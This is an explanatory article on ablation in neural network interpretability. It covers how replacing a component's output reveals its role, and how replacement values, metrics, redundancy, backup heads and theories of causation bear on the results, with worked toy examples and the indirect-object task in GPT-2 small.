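# Ablation in neural network interpretability: what removing a component shows about its use

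## What ablation is and what it acts on

Ablation is an experimental method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher runs the network on some input, replaces one part's output with a value that doesn't carry that part's information about the input, and measures how the network's final output changes. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, don't change, so the researcher can restore the part for the next run. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies networks' internal computation to explain what they do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the hope of mapping a network's structure and working out which components are responsible for what.

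In ablation, a component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace during a run. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give as examples a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an attention head and an entire transformer layer. A component's activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. Component size matters because ablating a layer with a dozen heads gives a single figure for all of them together.

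Ablation comes from neuroscience, where experimenters have removed tissue to learn its function for over two hundred years. In the early nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains. Without the cerebellum the animals lost coordination and balance, and without the cerebrum they lost motor function and judgment. His small lesions produced no specific deficits, so he concluded that cognitive functions are spread across the whole cerebrum, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. His contemporary Franz Joseph Gall replied that the loss of a function after an ablation does not prove that the removed part alone was responsible for it. This objection, described in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, applies almost unchanged to artificial networks. Later ablations localised vision to the occipital lobe and hearing to the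 temporal lobe, although *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* faults such methods for low resolution. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* lists several difficulties with studying lesions in human patients, including that the rest of the brain may compensate for an injury. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) both explicitly borrowed the procedure from neuroscience, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likewise treats ablations as the counterpart of lesion studies. Experimenters on networks have a large advantage over Flourens because their cuts are exact and reversible, and they can run the same input through the same network any number of times.

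Machine learning also has another, more common use of the word. The "ablation study" in a typical paper on a new system trains the system again without some module and reports how much worse it performs. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that such studies often serve to justify a design choice after the fact, while ablation in the neuroscientist's sense aims at insight into the model's internal structure. The two also answer different questions. A network that trains without a module can learn some other way of doing the job, so the retrained version shows whether the design needs the module. Ablation at run time gives the network no chance to relearn anything, and its result concerns the trained network as it stands. (*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* includes an experiment that falls in between: the researchers damaged networks, trained them further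 and looked at how well they recovered.)

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network to make it smaller or reduce the compute it needs, ideally with little change in its behavior. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* holds that pruning and ablation studies have objectives too different for meaningful comparison. This seems a little strict, since zeroing an attention head is the same operation and does the same measured damage whatever the reason for it. But an engineer pruning a network only needs to know that the damage is small, while a researcher who wants to understand the network also has to ask why.

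### How a transformer computes

Most of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

The model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two stages. The first stage, attention, consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text to the current position. The second stage, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, transforms the vector at each position separately.

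Neither stage overwrites the vector. Each head and each MLP block computes an output from it and adds that output to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and say that components "read from" it and "write to" it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at transformers, in which the stream does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. They also showed that the heads in one layer work independently, each adding its own vector. At the end of the last layer, then,

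final residual stream = embedding + the outputs of all attention heads + the outputs of all MLP blocks.

A normalisation step rescales this sum, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Because the stream is a sum, setting one component's output to zero deletes one term from it. Take a residual stream only two numbers long that starts at (0, 0), and let the first number become the logit for "Mary" and the second the logit for "John". Component A adds (6, −6), component B adds (−3, 3) and component C adds (4, 4), which makes (7, 1). For the normalisation, take the kind in the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, which divides a vector by its root mean square. For (7, 1) that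 is the square root of (49 + 1)/2, or 5. (The real step also multiplies by learned constants, here all equal to 1.)

| Run | Sum in the stream | Logits after rescaling | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| A zeroed | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | −1.2 |
| B zeroed | (10, −2) | (1.39, −0.28) | 1.66 |
| C zeroed | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | 2 |

Zeroing A reverses the answer, and zeroing B strengthens it because B's output favoured "John". Zeroing C, in the last row, leaves the gap in the raw sum at 6 because C added the same amount to both names. But the gap between the logits grows from 1.2 to 2, because the normalisation now divides by 3 instead of 5.

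So the sum is exact, but the step from the sum to the logits is not additive. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights. McGrath and colleagues hold the normalisation divisor at its value from the intact run to measure how much a layer's own output adds to a logit. With the divisor held at 5, zeroing C does not change the gap.

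The toy case also simplifies by having each of its three components write the same vector whatever happens to the others. In a real transformer, a later component computes its output from the stream, which includes what earlier components wrote. If B came after A and read what A wrote, zeroing A would delete A's term and probably change B's as well.

### The intervention and its effect

Researchers write an ablation as do(A = a), a notation from causal inference. It means replacing the function that normally computes component A with the constant a, then recomputing everything downstream. A therefore outputs a regardless of what the earlier parts of the network compute. This differs from selecting inputs on which A happens to equal a, because those inputs probably have other things in common too.

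The effect of the ablation is a difference in performance:

Δ = P(model with A ablated) − P(intact model),

where P is some measure of performance. Li and Janson define it in this order. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, subtract the other way round, so a reported sign means little without its formula. The sign also depends on what P measures. If P is an error score, damage makes Δ positive; if P is a score for success, damage makes it negative. In the toy example, with the gap between the two logits as P, zeroing A gives −1.2 − 1.2 = −2.4.

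What remains open is the value a, the replacement value. There are five main choices:

- Zero ablation puts in zero, or a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's activation on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation puts in its activation on a matched input that lacks only the information under study.
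- Optimal ablation puts in the constant that leaves the ablated model with the lowest expected loss.

Different replacement values can give very different results for the same component, and researchers use the terms for them loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, introduce ablation as zeroing and use "activation patching" when the new value comes from a run on another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count patching as a type of ablation and use "resample ablation" even when the other input is carefully matched.

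Miller and colleagues list the choices an experimenter has to make besides the replacement value: how finely to divide the network, whether to replace a component's output for every later component that uses it or for only one, at which token positions to replace it, whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the components under study or all the others. They compared seven well-known studies on these points and found that no two had used the same combination.

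### The indirect object task, and how to score it

A large share of this research uses a single small exercise, indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it on GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt reads:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

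The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get it is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and items. They made a second set from the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have the same grammar but no right answer, so they can supply replacement values that lack only the information the task needs.

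They identified a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads but covers only 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position, because most heads matter only at particular words. Miller and colleagues call it the most studied language model circuit in the literature. This makes the task worth learning, but it also calls for some caution, because much of what researchers believe about ablation rests on one type of sentence and one small model from 2019.

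Three metrics recur in these experiments. Loss is the quantity that training minimises. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model instead of with the correct answers, so an ablation that repaired a mistake would count as damage. This is sensible if the aim is to explain the model as it is, including its mistakes. Accuracy is the share of inputs the model gets right. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John", as in the last column of the table above.

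Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for intact GPT-2 small. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because the model also gave some probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The most likely reason for the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% is that comparing only two names leaves out every other word the model might rank first, although differences between the prompts may contribute.

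An ablation can look harmless on one of these metrics and severe on another. If an ablation cut the logit difference from 3.56 to 1 on every prompt, the model would lose most of its preference for the right name, but the two-name comparison would still come out right every time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer, like B in the toy example. Wang and colleagues found heads of that kind in GPT-2 small. However, the logit difference would not change if an ablation lowered both names' logits equally and made "the" the most probable next word.

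The measured effect of an ablation depends on the inputs as well as the metric. Ablating a head that copies names may have a large effect on IOI prompts and hardly any on arithmetic, and averaging over ordinary text, where IOI sentences are rare, could make the head look dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such results hold only for the prompts that produced them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference set unstated. The claim "head 9 matters" is therefore incomplete without these details, for example that replacing the head's output with its mean over the three-name prompts lowers the logit difference on IOI prompts by a stated amount.

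## What a removal can and cannot show in principle

Even a fully specified ablation result leaves open what the component does in a normal run, without ablation. Researchers draw three conclusions from such results. They call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, given a stated replacement value, inputs and metric. They call a set of components sufficient if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything outside the set. A component is used if its activation in the normal run, on a given input, carries information that affects the output.

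An experiment can test necessity and sufficiency directly, because both describe what happens after an intervention. Whether the network uses a component is a fact about a run without any intervention, so an ablation can only be evidence of use. The quality of that evidence depends on how the rest of the network reacts to the removal.

### Four ways to test a circuit

Two of the choices that Miller and colleagues list combine into four tests. One is whether to ablate components or restore them, and the other is whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. Restoring means running the model on a corrupted input, which lacks the information the task needs, and setting the components' activations to the values they had on the original input.

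| Input | What the experimenter does | Result if the circuit is right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablates the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Original | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The behaviour remains | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restores everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

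Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put the two tests on the original input on a common scale. They divide by the damage from ablating every candidate component at once:

kill = (intact score − score with the circuit ablated) / (intact score − score with everything ablated),

faithfulness = (score with the outside ablated − score with everything ablated) / (intact score − score with everything ablated).

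Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 when intact and 0 with everything ablated. Ablating everything except the circuit leaves 2.7, so faithfulness is 0.9. Ablating only the circuit leaves 2, so kill is 0.33. The circuit can do nearly the whole task by itself, yet the model keeps two thirds of its logit difference without it. This illustrates a point Heimersheim and Nanda stress, that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other.

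The two tests of sufficiency can also disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". On the original input, ablating the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word removes the answer. On a corrupted input of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its original activation already includes the information that the head copied. Restoring the head alone does not. But if the experimenter keeps the neuron and ablates everything else on the original input, the neuron has to recompute its activation from ablated inputs, and the circuit no longer produces the answer. Ablating everything outside a set of components is therefore the stricter test of sufficiency,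 because the set passes only if it contains the whole circuit, while a cross-section is enough to pass the restoration test.

### Four small cases

The relation between removing a component and the network's use of it is easiest to see in networks small enough to calculate by hand. In each example below, an input signal is 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. Component A passes the signal on, and the output y is 1 in the normal run. Removing a component sets its output to 0, and the effect of the removal is the drop in y.

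- Redundancy: A and B both pass on the signal, and y is 1 if either of them is 1.
- Backup: y is again 1 if either of them is 1, but B passes on the signal only when A fails to.
- Conjunction: A and B both pass on the signal, and y = A × B.
- Erasure: a third component D also passes on the signal, B outputs −A, and y = D + A + B.

The backup and erasure cases follow toy equations by McGrath and colleagues, who report both patterns in a real language model.

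| Case | Normal run | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunction | A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure | A = 1, B = −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the redundancy case, a researcher who removes one component at a time sees no change in the output, although the two together account for all of it. In the conjunction case, removing either component eliminates the entire output. A researcher who treats each drop as that component's share of the credit would assign 100% to A and 100% to B, for a total of 200%. In the erasure case, removing A doesn't change the output because B then has nothing to cancel, and removing B raises the output to 2.

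The rows for redundancy and backup are identical, but the normal runs differ. Under redundancy both components are active, while in the backup case B is inactive and A alone produces the behavior. Removing A doesn't reveal this difference, because the removal itself activates B.

### Shapley values

One might hope that a cleverer way of combining the removals would separate the two cases. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a network, it is the cost of removing a component averaged over every order in which one could remove them all. With two components there are two orders. Writing c for the cost of a removal, the value for A is

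½ [c(A) + (c(A and B) − c(B))].

The first term is the drop in performance from removing A while B is still there, and the second is the further drop from removing A after B has been removed. Under redundancy this gives ½ [0 + (1 − 0)] = ½, and by symmetry B also gets ½. The backup case has the same drops and therefore the same values, so B gets half the credit even though it did nothing in that run.

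This limit applies to any score calculated from removals, including Shapley values. Two components allow only three removals, and each removal has the same effect in both cases. Any score calculated from those effects must therefore be the same in both cases, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

Shapley values correct the double counting under conjunction. A and B each get ½ [1 + (1 − 1)] = ½, and these shares add up to 1, the total effect of removing both. But conjunction then has the same Shapley values as redundancy and backup, although individual removals distinguished it from both. In the erasure case, A gets ½ and B gets −½. The opposite signs show that A and B work against each other, which the zero effect of removing A does not.

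To tell backup from redundancy, a researcher has to look at the normal run, where B's activation is 1 under redundancy and 0 under backup. Restoration does this indirectly by copying B's value from the normal run into the run on the corrupted input, which gives an output of 1 under redundancy and 0 under backup. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, in which either input is enough. This analogy is right for removals, but it would predict the wrong result for this restoration.

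Restoration can also miss components. When the output requires both A and B, restoring either one alone gives 0 because the other is still missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states that, in circuits made of logic gates, ablation on the original input recovers all the members of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and the reverse is true of restoration. Both methods recover components whose contributions add up.

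Inspecting the normal run is not enough by itself either. Suppose the backup case also includes a component N that always outputs 0 and has no effect on anything. In the normal run, B and N both output 0, and slightly changing or removing either one leaves y the same. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone is guaranteed to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate both with the main component in place and without it. For B the effect rises from 0 to 1, while for N it stays at 0. The effect rises in the same way under redundancy, however, so the method finds components that could take over without showing whether they were already active.

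### Total and direct effects

Much of the trouble comes from letting the rest of the network react to the removal. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of changing component A from its normal value a to another value a′, for an output Y on an input u, as

TE = Y(u | do(A = a′)) − Y(u | do(A = a)).

Setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, so the second term is the intact model's output. The model recomputes everything downstream of A, as it does in an ordinary ablation, so ablation measures the total effect.

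The direct effect leaves out the reactions. The experimenter changes A and holds all the other components, M, at the values m(u) that they have in the normal run:

DE = Y(u | do(A = a′, M = m(u))) − Y(u).

Both definitions come from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) considers a drug that gives people headaches. Some of them take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes the effect of this extra aspirin, and its direct effect excludes it. Pearl defines two direct effects. The controlled direct effect fixes everyone's aspirin at one chosen dose, while the natural direct effect fixes it at the dose each patient would take without the drug. The two differ, for example, if a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural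 direct effect is then zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the controlled direct effect at a fixed dose above zero is not zero.

The formula above is the natural kind, since it holds the other components at the values they have without intervention. This is very hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl notes, it would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, whereas for a neural network it takes two runs.

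In the backup case, removing A has a total effect of 0. Its direct effect is −1, because with B held at 0 nothing replaces the lost signal. B's direct effect is 0, because B was contributing nothing. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how Robins and Greenland, in 1992, split a total effect into direct and indirect effects that add up to it. Here the indirect effect of removing A is +1, from B's response, and plain ablation measures only the sum of the two effects, 0.

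The direct effect does not measure use in the other cases. Under redundancy it is 0 for both components, since neither is needed while the other stays at 1. Under erasure it is −1 for A, because B is held at −1 after A is removed, although in the intact network B cancels A's contribution completely. A direct effect can also be zero for a component that the whole answer depends on. If A influences the output only through a later component C, holding C fixed blocks the only route. In a language model this affects every component at an earlier position in the text. McGrath and colleagues point out that information from such a component can reach the final position only through an attention head, so the component has no direct effect on the next word.

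### The "but for" test and actual causation

Ablating a component tests whether a model's behavior would have occurred without it. Lawyers use the same "but for" test to decide whether one event caused another. The modern form of the underlying theory is the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, in which an event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has taken this theory for granted.

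The "but for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either would have been enough, so the test counts neither as a cause. Ablation has the same problem when components are redundant, because removing one leaves another that can produce the same output. An unchanged output after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component has no role, even where a damaged output is good evidence that it has one.

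It is uncertain how often redundancy hides a component's effect in real networks. Perfect redundancy needs a ceiling. In Mueller's example, two neurons each push a later component close to its maximum, so the second adds little to the first. Without a ceiling, their contributions add, and removing either neuron has a visible effect. Mueller concedes that contributions in neural networks often do add, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. However, partial redundancy is enough to cause mistakes. Researchers usually keep only components whose measured effect exceeds some threshold, so two components that each look half as important as they are could both be left out of the circuit.

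The backup case corresponds to a different puzzle, which philosophers call preemption. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses its best-known example. Two people, Suzy and Billy, each aim a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, yet nearly everyone agrees that Suzy broke it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the general pattern as two routes that could each have produced the outcome, where one operates and something blocks the other. Mueller treats backup heads as preemption and expects a simple ablation to find the main component but not the backup. That holds only if the backup compensates incompletely for the main component's removal. In the toy case the backup is perfect, so removing A has no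 effect and the ablation misses it.

Lewis tried to save the theory by tracing chains of dependence. Even if the bottle would have broken anyway, its breaking might depend on an intermediate event that depended on Suzy's throw. But chains of dependence can also connect things that are not cause and effect. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to credit the boulder with the hiker's survival. Similarly, in erasure, B's output depends on A and the final output depends on B, but the final output does not depend on A.

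Halpern keeps the "but for" test and changes the conditions under which one applies it. In the definition of 2015, A = a is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. A = a and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is some set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds W at its actual values and changes A, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions. (Otherwise dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as the cause of a forest fire.)

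With W empty, this is the ordinary "but for" test. In the bottle story, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because holding fixed any fact about what actually happened would not make whether the bottle breaks depend on his throw. The backup case works the same way. If B is held at its actual value of 0, removing A brings the output to 0, so A is a cause and B is not.

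Under redundancy, changing A has no effect on the output while B is held at its actual value of 1, so A alone is not a cause. Neither is B alone, but the two together are. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause", and says the same of a match and a lightning strike that could each have started a forest fire. Under conjunction, A and B are each a cause in their own right. The definition therefore separates all three cases, whereas Shapley values gave A and B ½ each in all of them.

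Some other definitions count each redundant component as a full cause. The original Halpern–Pearl definition from 2001 does so because it also lets W take some values other than its actual ones, so one can imagine B switched off. The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, attributes to Wright, gives the same answer here. A is trivially a necessary element of the set that contains only A. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one and asks only that it be useful. The choice between "cause" and "part of a cause" hardly matters to a researcher deciding whether a component took part in a computation, because both definitions give the redundant components a role and the dormant backup none.

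A bigger difficulty for networks is that the result depends on which variables one includes. In the forest fire example, Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire came about (by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both) makes the lightning and the match each a full cause instead of part of one. Adding only a variable for "match but no lightning" makes the lightning the sole cause. Whether to treat a network layer as one component or as a dozen separate heads is a choice of this kind.

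Erasure raises a different problem. Holding B at −1 and removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0, so by the 2015 definition A is a cause of an output that it does nothing to change. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into someone's coffee and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote saves the victim's life, so it counts as a cause of the survival, which most people find unreasonable. Halpern solves this by ruling out contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. This works for stories about people, but it is hard to see how to apply it here. We could rule out A missing with B at −1 because the erasure network never produces that combination on its own. But the same rule would exclude the contingency that gave the right answer for the backup network,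 since that network never has A missing and B at 0 on an input that contains the signal.

Halpern's test also allows any set W of other components to be held fixed, whereas the direct effect always holds all of them fixed. The test can therefore detect a component that works only through later ones. But there can be too many sets to try them all. For one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, there could be up to 2^143 sets of other heads to hold fixed.

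Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this manageable by sampling. They patch a set of heads with values from another prompt, hold a randomly chosen set of later heads at their normal values, and average over many draws. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this reverses the ranking of the main name-moving heads and their backups. In ordinary patching, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. With later heads held fixed, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which is consistent with Halpern's account.

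The same idea helped less consistently in the search for circuits. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed gave worse circuits on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B than holding none fixed. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but lowered both kill and faithfulness. The benefit may have been less consistent partly because the search already removed heads in sets. Removing a main head together with its backup shows their joint effect, so the backup doesn't need to be held fixed.

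### Double dissociation

The arguments so far concern a single behaviour, but lesion research also compares two. Some patients with brain damage cannot form lasting new memories but can repeat a string of digits normally. Others can form lasting memories but struggle to repeat the digits. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs the first task and spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse.

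Unlike a single dissociation, a double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply more fragile than the other. If removing component A ruins arithmetic but leaves grammar intact, arithmetic may just be more fragile, and any disturbance of the same size might have ruined it. If removing component B then ruins grammar but leaves arithmetic intact, fragility cannot explain both results, because each task would have to be more fragile than the other.

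Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a related comparison across several tasks. Their "net" score is a circuit's "kill" (the damage that removing it does to its own task, capped at 1) minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. A circuit with a kill of 0.8 and an average damage of 0.9 to other tasks would score −0.1. On Qwen3-1.7B, one method that ranks heads by gradients matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It repeatedly ranked the same heads near the top for different tasks. These circuits would have looked like good explanations of the individual tasks if judged only by necessity.

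The usual objection to double dissociation is that it doesn't establish two separate mechanisms. Suppose a network succeeds at the first task if 2A + B is at least 2, and at the second if A + 2B is at least 2. With A and B both at 1, each sum is 3 and the network succeeds at both tasks. Removing A lowers the first sum to 1 and the second to 2, so the network fails only the first task. Removing B makes it fail only the second. This is a perfect double dissociation, although both components contribute to both tasks and differ only in how much they contribute to each. Accuracy would not reveal this overlap, but a graded metric that tracked the sums would, because removing either component lowers both.

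Two of the four results in a double dissociation are findings of no damage and, like any such finding, they don't show that the removed component is unused. If grammar survives the removal of component A, A may have nothing to do with grammar, or it may normally do half of the grammatical processing and have a backup that takes over.

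## Zero, mean, resampled and fitted replacement values

In the toy networks above, an output of 0 means that the signal is absent, so 0 is the obvious "off" value. Trained networks have no such value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that no output of a transformer component means "nothing", so anyone ablating one has to choose a replacement value. Later components process that value like any other, so some of the measured damage may come from the value itself rather than from the loss of the component.

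### The five formulas

Let A(x) be the component's activation on input x, M(x) the intact model's output, and M(x, a) the output when the experimenter sets that activation to a. Each kind of ablation is a rule for choosing a. The table lists the rules that Li and Janson set out, where X and X′ are independent random draws from a chosen set of inputs and E is the average over such draws.

| Ablation | Replacement value a | What it deletes | What it leaves |
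|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Whatever varies across the set | The component's average output |
| Resample | A(X′) | The link between the activation and the current input | The average and the usual spread around it |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Whatever differs between x and its matched input π(x) | Whatever the two inputs share |
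| Optimal | a*, the constant that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | Whatever varies across the set | The constant that does the least damage |

In optimal ablation, the loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. In counterfactual ablation, the rule π turns each input into its matched one. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a two-digit number greater than 12. Li and Janson follow earlier work and change the first year to end in "01", which makes every two-digit completion equally valid and leaves the rest of the sentence the same.

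The biggest difference in the table is between zero and the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Wang and colleagues used the mean in their work on the indirect object task because later components may rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias, a constant added for every input. Zero ablation gave them noisy results.

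Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation both preserve information that is constant across the reference set. They consider this an advantage because it lets researchers isolate a narrow language task without disrupting general grammar processing.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and a later component subtracts 5 from whatever it receives. In the intact network, the result is −1 or 1. Only the output's deviation from 5 carries information about the input, since the 5 is the same for every input. We define the error of an ablation as the average squared difference between the ablated result and the intact one.

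- Zero ablation makes the result −5 on every input. This is off by 4 where the result should be −1 and by 6 where it should be 1, so the cost is (16 + 36)/2 = 26.
- Mean ablation puts in 5, which makes the result 0. This is always off by 1, so the cost is 1.
- Resample ablation puts in the right value half the time, at no cost. The other half of the time the result is off by 2, which costs 4, so the average cost is 2.
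- Optimal ablation also puts in 5 and costs 1, since no other constant does better.

In this example, replacing the component's output with any constant a increases the loss by 1 + (a − 5)². The 1 is the variance of the output and comes from losing the information it carries. Zero ablation adds another 25 because it also removes the constant that the later component depends on.

In this example, the squared error from counterfactual ablation depends on the matched inputs. If the matched input always has the opposite value, every result is off by 2 and the squared error is 4. If the matched input is neutral and makes the component output 5, the squared error is 1.

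Suppose a second component outputs 5 on every input. Zero ablation increases the loss by 25, while mean, resample and optimal ablation leave it unchanged. A researcher who used zero ablation would rank this component almost as high as the first, at 25 against 26, although it carries no information about the input.

The effect of zero ablation on the loss also depends on an arbitrary choice of which component does which arithmetic. Suppose someone moves the subtraction of 5 from the later component into the original one, which then outputs −1 or 1. The network computes the same function as before, but zero ablation now raises the loss by 1 instead of 26. The increases under mean, resample and optimal ablation don't change. In this sense zero is, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, an arbitrary value to the model.

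### When the mean is not the best constant

The mean and the optimum coincide in this example because of how it is built. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the model's output depends linearly on the component, with a strength that does not vary with the component's activation. If either condition fails, the best constant can differ from the mean.

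Suppose the component outputs 4 on 80% of inputs and 6 on the other 20%, and the loss is now the absolute error. The mean is 4.4, which is off by 0.4 on most inputs and by 1.6 on the rest, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. The best constant is 4, which is exact on 80% of inputs and off by 2 on the others, for an average loss of 0.4. It does better because it matches the most common output, but like the mean, it carries no information about the current input.

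The mean can be an even worse replacement when the later computation is nonlinear. Suppose a component outputs −1 or 1 equally often and a later component squares it. The result is 1 on every input, so the sign makes no difference. Resampling the output or replacing it with a constant 1 leaves the result unchanged. But the mean is 0, so mean ablation changes every result from 1 to 0 and makes an irrelevant signal look important. Computation in real networks is highly nonlinear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute for the component's actual output.

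The optimum in a real network has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks. This finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one, so the measured damage may be somewhat higher than the true minimum.

### The objections from causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* generalises ablation into a test of hypotheses about how a network works. If a hypothesis implies that two inputs are equivalent for some component, swapping the component's activations between them should not hurt the network's performance. The method replaces activations with resampled ones instead of zeros or means, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits it with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. Causal scrubbing's developers raised three objections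 to zero and mean ablation.

They first argue that both methods take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way. The mean of a component's activations may not resemble any of them. If the activations lie on a ring, for example, their mean is in the empty middle. Training never shaped the network's response to such a value, so the ablated model may perform worse or better than it should.

They also argue that the effect on measured performance is unpredictable. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting one module to its mean makes the prediction larger, even though the module is unimportant for the data at hand. Mean ablation then increases the error on inputs where the model usually guesses too high, making the module look useful, and reduces the error where the model usually guesses too low, making the module look harmful. Scoring the ablated model against the intact one, as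 Li and Janson do, would remove the apparent improvement but still register damage from ablating a module that doesn't matter.

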